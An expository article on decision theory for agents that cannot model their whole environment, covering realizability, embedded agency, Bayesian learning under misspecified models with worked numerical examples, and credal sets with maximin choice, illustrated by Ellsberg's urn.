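# Decision theory for agents that cannot model their whole environment

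## What does it mean that an agent cannot model its whole environment?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choices will lead to. An agent can be anything that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot, or a chess program. In the standard theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, the agent gives a probability to each way the world might be and takes the action with the best average result.

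The strongest theorems about how well such an agent learns also assume that one of the possibilities it considers matches the world exactly. This is close enough to true for a gambler at a roulette table, but it is hard to see how it could be true for an agent that is physically part of the world it reasons about. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked what such an agent can do instead. The most developed answer is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020.

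### A robot with two levers

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) explains the basic vocabulary with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. A similar example is a robot with two levers. At each step, the robot pulls one lever (its *action*) and sees whether a token drops (its *observation*). Its *reward* is 1 if a token drops and 0 otherwise. Its *history* is the record of all its actions and observations so far.

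A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action for every history. "Pull left; if a token drops, pull left again, otherwise pull right" is a policy for two pulls. The *environment* returns the observations, and is formally a function $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ that gives the probability of observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together determine the probability of each history, and therefore the robot's expected total reward, $V(\pi, \mu)$.

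The robot does not know which environment it faces, so it works with *hypotheses*, which are candidate environments. Suppose it has two. Under both, the right lever drops a token half the time. Under the hypothesis "generous" the left lever pays with probability 0.8, and under "stingy" with probability 0.2. The robot's *prior*, its probabilities before any evidence, gives each hypothesis 0.5. Now it pulls left and a token drops. *Bayesian updating* multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and rescales so that the results add up to 1. The new probability of "generous" is

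$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

A second pull of the left lever would now yield $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ tokens on average, compared with 0.5 for the right lever. If no token had dropped, the left lever's average would be 0.32, so the robot should switch.

*Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of what the agent cares about, here the total number of tokens. The policy quoted above has an expected utility of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.09$. None of the seven other policies that do not toss coins has an expected utility above 1. Pulling left first is better because it gives the robot evidence about which hypothesis is true, whereas the right lever behaves the same under both.

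*Regret* compares the robot with a rival that knew the environment from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \mu) - V(\pi, \mu).$$

If the left lever is generous, the rival pulls it twice and averages 1.6 tokens. The robot averages 1.54, so its regret is 0.06. If the left lever is stingy, the rival pulls the right lever twice for 1 token, while the robot averages 0.64, so its regret is 0.36. When the pulls never end, theorists usually give later rewards less and less weight so that the total stays finite, and they ask whether regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

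### Why the true environment is missing from the list

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero, however small. Game theorists speak of a "grain of truth". Under this assumption a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies, which Gelb cites in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025): as long as the agent keeps to its policy, its predictions of what will happen come to match what does happen. (It can still be wrong forever about what would have happened under some other policy.)

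If the left lever pays with probability 0.7, both of the robot's hypotheses are false. This is easy to fix by giving the robot more hypotheses. But adding hypotheses doesn't always work, for reasons that have little to do with each other.

Suppose a supercomputer runs a weather simulation whose result decides whether a token drops. A robot with a modest processor cannot run that simulation, so it cannot use the hypothesis that describes its environment. More generally, Appel and Kosoy (2020) write in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that when the environment takes more computation than the learning algorithm has, no hypothesis the algorithm can compute describes the environment perfectly. The physical world takes far more computation than any learning algorithm has. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical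 RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, therefore call realizability implausible for any agent in open-ended use.

AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a prior over all computable environments. This prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment positive probability, as long as that environment is computable. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, which makes it more computationally powerful than every environment it considers, so none of them could contain an AIXI.

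If heat from the robot's own processor can jam the left lever, the robot has to predict how much computation it is about to do in order to predict the lever exactly. The computation in the room includes the robot's own as well as any other computation there. Gelb calls this difficulty "irreflexivity", meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis whose computational complexity exceeds its own. An agent that plans changes to its own code faces the same difficulty because it needs a model of itself.

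Agents that predict the robot create a different problem. Suppose an engineer behind the wall has a copy of the robot's program and places the token behind the lever the robot will not pull. To predict which lever has the token behind it, the robot must predict the engineer, who is predicting the robot. Gelb's version has two characters, Omega and Bob. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob has no perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy concluded that an environment with agents that predict us is never one of the hypotheses we explicitly consider.

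### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the best-known account of these difficulties, and it describes two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world.

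Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Their mathematical example of a dualistic agent is AIXI. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. They add that these features overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's channels begin.

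"Embedded Agency" objects to AIXI because AIXI makes sense of rational action only by placing the agent outside, and above, the world it acts in. The objection is not that nobody could run AIXI, since the paper accepts such theories if they explain something about agents that do run. Because Emmy is part of her world while Alexei is outside his, her situation differs from his in kind, and an approximation to AIXI need not help her.

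### The self-prediction paradox

Kosoy's interview also contains a short argument that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. Nobody can tell you what you will do, because you may listen and do the opposite.

Suppose the robot now reads a card before each pull, with a prediction $p$ that is either "left" or "right". Let $f(p)$ be the lever it pulls after reading $p$. The prediction comes true only if $f(p) = p$. A contrary robot has $f(\text{left}) = \text{right}$ and $f(\text{right}) = \text{left}$, so neither card can be correct, however much whoever wrote it knows about the robot. An obedient robot makes either card correct, and a robot that ignores the card makes exactly one of them correct. If the robot writes the card itself, as part of its own deliberation, the contrary robot cannot foresee its own action.

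Having the card state a probability $q$ that the robot will pull left helps for some robots but not all. If the robot responds by pulling left with probability $1 - q$, the card is right when $q = 1/2$. More generally, some value of $q$ is right whenever the probability that the robot pulls left varies continuously with $q$. But if the robot pulls right when $q$ is at least $1/2$ and left otherwise, every value of $q$ is wrong.

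Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, notes a similarity to other puzzles of self-reference, including the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. His proof uses much the same construction. Given any candidate predictor, one writes a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, drew from such paradoxes a principle against circularity in choices, modeled on the one that Bertrand Russell and others adopted for the logical paradoxes. Gaifman then used this principle to derive constraints on predicting one's own choices.

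Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox proves only the obvious fact that one cannot predict an action while acting to disprove one's own prediction. This seems right as a point about determinism, since an observer who keeps the card in a sealed envelope can be correct every time. It is less reassuring for decision theory, because an agent that consults its model of the world when it chooses has access to whatever the model implies about its own action. Even a robot that simply collects tokens, with no disposition to rebel, will prove the card wrong every time if the engineer puts the token behind the lever that the card does not name.

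### Must the whole be larger than the part?

An agent might well carry an exact description of a world that includes the agent. Demski and Garrabrant sum up the trouble with self-models in the sentence "An agent can't fit inside its own head," but as a claim about size this is false, or at least it does not follow from the agent's being part of the world. The description of a whole can be shorter than the description of a part. A program of a few lines can print every string of a thousand binary digits, yet most of those strings individually have no description much shorter than a thousand digits. The universe could likewise follow from short laws and a simple beginning, while a full description of one robot in it takes volumes. A program can also contain its own complete text; programmers call such a program a quine.

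This objection concerns the length of a program, so it doesn't affect the argument that the world is too complex to compute. Even a short program can take more time to run than the robot has.

The argument from the agent's place inside the world holds only in part. The robot may have the description, but it cannot in general use it to simulate the world up to its own next action. If the robot needs $T$ steps to decide, and deciding includes a step-by-step simulation of a world that contains the robot, then the simulation alone takes at least $T$ steps, which leaves none for using the result. Shortcuts exist for simple robots, such as one that always pulls left, but no shortcut works for all programs, because a program can run the proposed shortcut on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant largely accept this. They write that an agent smaller than the world might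 know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They class this as *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. Realizability in the sense the theorems need still fails, because a Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the next observation, and the agent cannot get them from a description whose consequences it cannot compute.

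The argument from other agents is the strongest. It doesn't depend on size, and it shows that for some agents the assumption of mutual prediction is contradictory as well as unrealistic. Two rock-paper-scissors players who both play to win, for example, cannot each predict the other's move. Game theory avoids the contradiction with an equilibrium in which each player picks each move with probability 1/3, but as Demski and Garrabrant remark, this assumes the players already know what their world is like, without explaining how they could have learned it. The argument does require an opponent who responds to the agent, so an engineer who never looks at the robot's program counts only as part of the machinery behind the wall.

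A commenter on Gelb's essay raised a different doubt, that learning may not require the agent to compute its hypotheses. Suppose that a hidden function assigns a number to every network of points and lines, and that the number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large networks. Yet an agent can identify the function by asking for its value on a single network of $n$ points in which every pair is connected, because the answer is $n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replying in the same thread accepted the example but doubted that it generalizes, because it would be extraordinarily lucky if a set of hypotheses that people could actually write down, and that an agent could feasibly learn, contained an exact description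 of the universe. That seems right, but the example does show that a function can be too complex to compute and still be possible to learn, so inferring that something is unlearnable because it is too complex to compute requires a further argument in each case.

### Savage's small worlds

The problem that remains after the objection is largely how much an agent can work out before it has to act. Savage, one of the founders of decision theory, warned about this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which contains the axioms behind the usual argument for maximizing expected utility. Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage wrote there that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a *small world*. A small world is a simplified description of a decision that leaves out most of the distinctions a full description,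 the *grand world*, would draw.

Savage associated his theory with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." His son quotes both in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore calls a world small if it is feasible to always look before leaping.

Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another, but nobody's first reactions are. On Binmore's reading, Savage therefore meant "looking" as a process in which the agent imagines each piece of information it might receive, asks what it would then believe, and revises until no contradictions are left. The prior is the result of this process. Savage did this himself when his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais turned out to violate his own axioms. With two levers and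 two pulls, the agent has only eight policies to compare, but with ten pulls it has $2^{1023}$, roughly a 1 followed by 308 zeros.

Savage's worry is milder than Emmy's because it doesn't depend on self-reference, so a decision-maker outside the world could share it. But Binmore draws a conclusion from it that also applies to Emmy. An agent with limited computing power will think through the likely events and neglect the barely possible ones. When a neglected event happens, the agent would be foolish not to think again, and it may then reverse judgments that Bayesian updating alone would have left in place.

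## What goes wrong when all of an agent's hypotheses are false?

Binmore's decision-maker at least notices when a neglected event happens. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false may not notice that anything is wrong, because updating only compares the hypotheses with one another. The agent can therefore become almost certain of one hypothesis even if none of them is any good.

When the truth is on the list, there is a strong guarantee. Suppose an agent only predicts, and gives the true environment $\mu$ a prior probability of $w$. The probability $\xi$ that it gives to any sequence of observations is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so $\xi$ is at least $w$ times the true probability. Now score each prediction by its *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. After $n$ observations,

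$$-\ln \xi(o_1 \dots o_n) \le -\ln \mu(o_1 \dots o_n) + \ln(1/w).$$

With $w = 1/1000$, the agent's total loss is never more than 6.9 above that of someone who knew the truth, however long the agent runs.

The broadest prior of this kind is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every computable environment a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The predictor's extra loss in an environment with a 1,000-bit program is therefore at most about 693.

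But the prior leaves out any world that contains an agent using it, because the predictor is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. AIXI, which plans with a prior of this kind, has the same problem. A computable approximation also fails, because it never learns to predict the computable sequence in which each bit is the one to which it assigns the lower probability.

### Fifty-five heads

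Suppose the robot watches a fair coin and has two hypotheses, one giving heads probability 0.25 and the other 0.75. It starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds for the second hypothesis by $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and each tail divides them by 3, so after $H$ heads and $T$ tails the odds are $3^{H-T}$. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, the robot's odds for the second hypothesis are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, even though it is false.

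Getting 55 heads is not unusual. A fair coin gives one side a lead of ten or more in about 37% of runs of this length. But the robot would now pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and at that price it loses 25 cents per ticket on average. More tosses make the robot's overconfidence worse, because after 10,000 tosses a typical lead is about 100, which gives odds of a 48-digit number to one. The lead also keeps returning to zero, so the robot keeps switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

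The 55 heads are 20 fewer than the favored hypothesis predicts, a gap of more than four standard deviations. A statistician would reject both hypotheses, but Bayes' rule has no step for rejecting every hypothesis.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through a similar example with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. They also consider a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which makes 0.8 the better hypothesis. The agent eventually settles on 0.8, but after 50 tosses there is still about a one in ten chance that it doesn't favor 0.8. If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, that chance would be below one in ten thousand.

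### The closest false hypothesis

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis $p$ fits the truth $\mu$ by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$D(\mu \,\|\, p) = \sum_o \mu(o) \ln \frac{\mu(o)}{p(o)},$$

which is the extra logarithmic loss per observation, on average, from predicting with $p$ instead of $\mu$. It is zero only if the two agree. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why Bayesian learning depends on this quantity. The logarithm of the odds for $p$ over $q$ is a sum with one term per observation, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches $D(\mu \| q) - D(\mu \| p)$. Unless the difference is zero, the odds grow or shrink exponentially. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.054 for the hypothesis 0.75 and 0.274 for the hypothesis 0.25, so the odds for 0.75 grow by a factor of about 1.25 per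 toss. For a fair coin both divergences are 0.144, and chance decides.

The general result goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the *posterior* (the agent's probabilities after updating) becomes confined to a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. In the usual modern statement, these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the set has more than one member, the posterior need not settle within it, as the fair coin illustrates. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved, again under conditions, that the posterior concentrates near the closest hypotheses for much larger classes. More data reduces the influence of a bad prior, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026)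 notes that it generally does not correct a false model. The posterior keeps narrowing around the closest hypothesis, and its width is no longer a reliable guide to how far off the estimate may be.

Part of the original guarantee survives, because the inequality above holds for every hypothesis on the list, true or false, with $w$ as that hypothesis's prior probability. The agent's logarithmic loss is therefore never much higher than that of its best hypothesis. But logarithmic loss depends on every detail of the observations, and the agent may care about only one of them.

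Suppose the robot's room has a panel of 20 lights on the wall, each on 90% of the time, independently of everything else. The left lever drops a token with probability 0.8, and the right lever drops one with probability 0.5. The robot has two hypotheses. "Panel" is exactly right about the lights but gives the left lever a probability of 0.2. "Lever" is right about both levers but treats each light as a fair coin toss. When the robot pulls left, the divergence of Panel is 0.83, all of it from the token. The divergence of Lever is 0.37 for each light, or 7.4 in total. The odds for Panel therefore grow by a factor of almost 700 per pull. The robot becomes certain of Panel, moves to the right lever, and collects 0.5 tokens per pull instead of 0.8.

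The robot will not find out, because the two hypotheses agree about the right lever. Forcing it to pull left forever wouldn't help either, because the lights would still make Panel the better predictor overall. In that case, it would take at least three lights to mislead the robot.

### When the agent misses the closest hypothesis

An agent can go wrong, at least for a long stretch of learning, even when the closest hypothesis is also the best one for its purposes. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment is an example. It uses linear regression, which models a number as a weighted sum of other numbers plus random noise. In their simulated data, only four of the inputs mattered, out of up to 50 in one version and up to 100 in another. All the hypotheses assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but about half of the data points had no noise at all, with every input and the output equal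 to zero.

The closest hypothesis in this class has exactly the right weights and the smallest squared errors. Yet the posterior favored complicated hypotheses that used many irrelevant inputs, and over the first hundred data points the agent's average squared error was about three times that of the closest hypothesis. The agent eventually recovered, but much later with 100 inputs than with 50. When the assumption about noise was true, the extra inputs did no harm. The simulations suggest, but can't prove, that the agent would never recover with unlimited inputs. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a failure of this kind for a more artificial problem.

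This doesn't violate the guarantee about logarithmic loss. A Bayesian agent predicts with an average over hypotheses, which can behave unlike any of them. Here the average gained a great deal by being very confident at the noiseless points, and lost less at the other points, where its predictions were wrong. Its logarithmic loss was lower than that of the best single hypothesis, by a margin that had a probability below $e^{-30}$ under the agent's own prior. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example "evilly" and that it remains to be seen how often real data behave this way.

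### When the agent's actions change the evidence

The closest hypothesis has been fixed so far, but it can depend on what an agent does, because the agent collects data only about the actions it takes. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for revenue of 20. She believes that average sales at price $x$ are $a - bx$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, so all her hypotheses are false.

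If she always charges 2, the hypothesis that fits best is $a = 40$, $b = 3$. It correctly predicts her sales at that price, but it also predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so she switches. If she always charges 10, the hypotheses that fit her sales all imply that the low price would earn more, so she switches back, and neither price is stable.

A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a policy that is optimal given a belief that includes only the hypotheses closest to the truth in the situations the policy produces. With several players, this must hold for each of them. The monopolist has exactly one such equilibrium. She charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and believes that $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$, which makes the two prices look equally good. Her belief is wrong about average sales at both prices, and she loses 48 in expected revenue each time she charges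 10 instead of 2.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game in their framework, with finitely many actions and outcomes, has such an equilibrium. They also proved that if the behavior of Bayesian players settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. But behavior might never settle, and the theorem does not limit how much reward the agent loses.

### Betting against Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a thought experiment, *Dutch-booking Bayesians*, in which Bob, unlike the monopolist, faces an opponent who is trying to exploit him. The opponent, Omega, chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask. Each has an even chance that the answer is yes, but Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the people it bets with. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

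Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer, so he will always bet, whatever else he believes. If he gives "yes" a probability of at least 1/2, he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on yes, and otherwise he expects at least that much from betting on no. But the bets he would make on the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong. His average is $\frac14 \times 1.10 - \frac34 \times 1$, a loss of 47.5 cents per round. Gelb concludes that Bob must either accept this loss or believe in a strange causal structure in which his bet affects the answer. Her other character, Ingrid, holds a set of distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them, so she refuses to play.

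The label "Dutch book" is slightly too strong. A Dutch book is usually a set of bets that guarantees a loss and that a bookmaker could put together without knowing more than the bettor. Omega knows the answers, and losing to someone who knows them doesn't show that a bettor's beliefs are inconsistent. Bob could also toss a coin for his answer after hearing the question. If Omega can't foresee the toss, Bob is right half the time and does earn his 5 cents.

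Even if Omega can foresee Bob's bet, Bob could still save himself by adding one hypothesis to his prior, "whatever I bet, I am wrong three quarters of the time." The hypothesis is simple, and after enough rounds he would believe it and refuse to bet. This Omega therefore exploits only agents with a certain kind of prior, and Bob can repair his once someone has described Omega to him. The more worrying problem is that his prior would need a suitable hypothesis for every way in which a better predictor might exploit him.

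### How much can a Bayesian repair?

Enlarging the hypothesis class helps with some sequences but not all. If the robot allows every probability of heads from 0 to 1, and considers them equally likely at first, then after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it works well for the fair coin. It also does tolerably if the coin strictly alternates, since its prediction approaches 1/2. But Gelb also considers a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it favors the wrong side for roughly the first third of every run. Adding hypotheses that describe such runs would fix this, but the class would still leave out other sequences.

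Enlarging the class can also do harm, as it did in the regression experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that an agent would generally need a class containing every mixture of its members to learn as fast as if the model were correct. They consider this impractical for regression. The arguments in the previous section also imply that no class an embedded agent can use will contain its whole world.

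Another reply is to update more cautiously. A *tempered posterior* raises the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power $\eta$ below 1 before multiplying by the prior:

$$\text{posterior}(p) \propto \text{prior}(p) \times p(\text{data})^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of only 3 to 1. But a lead of 100 after 10,000 tosses brings the odds back to 59,000 to 1, so a fixed $\eta$ only delays the false certainty. Tempering also leaves the ranking of the hypotheses unchanged when they start with equal priors, so the robot with the panel of lights still ends up believing Panel.

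Tempering works much better when the agent already has a good hypothesis but is failing to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries several values of $\eta$ on the data. For each value, it computes the total loss from making each prediction with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior, rather than with the average of the hypotheses. It then keeps the value with the smallest total loss. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes chose values around 0.4 and needed only about twice as much data as with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. Learning $\eta$ by ordinary Bayesian methods failed.

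A more radical change replaces logarithmic loss with a loss that measures only what the agent cares about. Jewson reviews many such methods under the name Gibbs posteriors. If the robot scores its hypotheses only on tokens, it learns from its pulls of the left lever that Lever is better. This seems like the right fix for that example, but the designer has to know in advance which observations matter. A loss function also has no natural scale. Multiplying it by ten doesn't change which hypothesis is best but makes the agent much more confident in it, so something other than Bayes' rule has to set the agent's confidence.

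The last reply, that some errors are too small to matter, is often right. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate rises with her income, but who wrongly believes that each extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If she fits a straight line to her tax bills, and the random part of her income follows a normal distribution, the slope she learns equals the true average rate on an extra dollar at her level of effort, so she works the optimal amount. If she instead assumes that tax is proportional to income, she underestimates the rate on an extra dollar and works too much.

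Pinsker's inequality also gives a general bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's predictions for an action have divergence $D$ from the truth, its estimate of that action's expected reward is off by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If $D$ is at most 0.0002 for every available action, the agent loses at most 0.02 in expected reward on a single choice. This requires a small divergence even for actions the agent doesn't take, and the monopolist's sales at one price may reveal little about demand at the other. The agent also can't determine $D$ from its own posterior. After 55 heads, the robot was almost certain of a hypothesis with a divergence of 0.144, for which the bound allows an error of 0.27.

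## How can an agent decide with a set of models instead of one?

The robot that watched the fair coin had two hypotheses about the chance of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, and both were false. It could instead have held the weaker but true belief that the chance lies somewhere between them. But a robot that believes only this can't compute a single expected reward for each policy, so it needs a different rule for choosing a policy.

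A *credal set* is a set $C$ of probability distributions that together express one belief. It must also be closed and convex, two conditions that come up again below. For any quantity $f$ that depends on what happens, such as the reward from a policy, the *lower expectation* is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives:

$$\underline{E}_C[f] = \min_{p \in C} E_p[f].$$

The *upper expectation* takes the maximum instead of the minimum. Under the robot's weaker belief, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads has a lower expectation of 25 cents and an upper expectation of 75 cents. An agent that follows the *maximin rule* chooses the policy whose reward has the highest lower expectation. If the true distribution is in $C$, the agent's true expected reward is at least as high as this lower expectation.

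The statistician Peter Walley treated these two numbers as prices. The lower expectation is the most the agent would pay for the ticket, and the upper expectation is the least it would sell one for. The robot doesn't trade at prices between 25 and 75 cents. An agent with a single distribution has only one price, so it will always take at least one side of any bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out. This is why Bob kept betting against Omega, while Ingrid could refuse.

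Aryal and colleagues ran a maximin agent on a version of the two levers in which an unknown mechanism resets the chances at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The maximin agent always pulls the lever with the higher minimum chance and averages at least 0.4 tokens per pull. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents it was compared with. But each of those agents started out certain of one extreme combination of chances, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would have pulled the same lever as the maximin agent. The experiment therefore shows that Bayesian agents can do worse than a maximin agent when their priors are arbitrary, but not when their priors are sensible.

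### Closed and convex sets

A set is closed if it contains its limit points. Suppose the robot believed only that the chance of heads was above 0.25. Then there would be no worst case, because for any chance above 0.25 there is a lower one that is also above 0.25. If the set also includes the limit point 0.25, that is the worst case.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The robot might believe that the chance of heads is either exactly 0.25 or exactly 0.75, and convexity then forces it to add everything in between. This makes no difference to a maximin agent, because the expectation under a mixture is an average of the expectations under its parts:

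$$E_{\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q}[f] = \lambda E_p[f] + (1-\lambda) E_q[f] \ge \min(E_p[f], E_q[f]).$$

No mixture can be worse than the worst of its components, so all the lower expectations stay the same. When there are finitely many outcomes, the lower expectations also determine the set. It consists of every distribution $p$ with $E_p[f] \ge \underline{E}_C[f]$ for all $f$, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes.

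Requiring the set to be convex erases some information. Suppose one member gives two events a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and the events are independent under both. The equal mixture gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives both together 5/18, when independence would require 1/4. A convex set therefore can't represent the belief that two events are independent and have the same unknown probability. A maximin agent loses nothing by this, but agents with other decision rules might.

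Convexity also makes computation easier, because if the set is a polytope (a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners), the agent only has to check the corners. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) develop a theory of computation that orders credal sets by information. Smaller sets are more informative, and a single distribution is the most informative. They prove that the map from a credal set to its lower and upper probabilities is continuous with respect to this order, so an agent can start with a rough polytope that contains the credal set and refine it for as long as it has time. If it stops early, its probability bounds are wider than necessary but still correct.

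Their theory also covers events with an incomplete description. Suppose a sensor reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Readings between 0.8 and 0.85 are definitely critical, readings below 0.7 or above 0.95 are definitely not, and the rest are unclassified. The probability of a critical reading is then between 0.05 and 0.25, even though the distribution of the readings is known exactly. With a credal set of distributions, one takes the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound across the set.

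### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case for using sets of distributions. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can bet on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, for a prize of 1. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow."

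No single distribution can explain both preferences. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the three colors, preferring red to black requires $r > b$. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires $b + y > r + y$, which means $b > r$.

The credal set for the urn contains every distribution with $r = 1/3$, $b$ between 0 and 2/3, and $y = 2/3 - b$. The lower expectations are:

| Bet | Expected prize | Lower expectation |
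|---|---|---|
| Red | $1/3$ | $1/3$ |
| Black | $b$ | $0$ |
| Red or yellow | $1 - b$ | $1/3$ |
| Black or yellow | $2/3$ | $2/3$ |

A maximin agent has both of the usual preferences, which is some evidence, though not decisive, that the rule describes people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these preferences are robust in many experiments but far from universal, and some experiments suggest that they are rarer than most people in the field assume. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain them as a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. They show that an agent with ordinary probabilities can make the same choices if it suspects that the bet is rigged.

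The agent can also avoid the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin and betting on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then $\frac12 b + \frac12(\frac23 - b) = \frac13$, whatever the value of $b$. This makes the coin toss as good as the bet on red, even though the bets on black and yellow each have a lower expectation of 0 on their own.

This works only if the contents of the urn don't depend on the toss. If someone could fill the urn after seeing the toss, the lower expectation would be 0 again. The order of a random step and an unknown one therefore matters in the usual mathematics of convex sets, which makes it awkward to write programs with them. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) removes this dependence on order in a programming language by naming every source of ignorance. An imprecise coin in this language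 is the same variable as an ordinary coin, but with its weight left free instead of fixed.

Hedging also answers an objection by the philosopher Adam Elga. You are about to be offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin you know nothing about. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5, but each bet alone has a lower expectation of −10, which seems to be a reason to refuse it. Elga argued in 2010 that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could rule out refusing both bets, but acknowledged in an erratum that some do. The maximin rule does if the agent compares whole policies, because accepting both has a lower expectation of 5 and refusing both has a lower expectation of 0. The rule fails here only if the agent judges each bet without considering the other.

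### From Levi and Walley to Gilboa and Schmeidler

Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. In the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued for distinguishing two states of mind that look similar from outside. In one, a person has a definite probability but can't find it by introspection. In the other, the person has no definite probability. Levi thought the second case was the interesting one, and compared it to a committee whose members disagree. Ellsberg's urn supports him in one respect, since a person with a definite but hidden probability would have no reason to show both of the usual preferences.

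Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) turned the idea into a full theory of statistics, with lower expectations as its basic quantity. Walley required an agent's buying prices to satisfy consistency conditions. For example, the agent must not be willing to pay more for a collection of gambles than the collection could ever return. Troffaes explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) that this condition fails exactly when no distribution satisfies all the prices, so that the credal set is empty.

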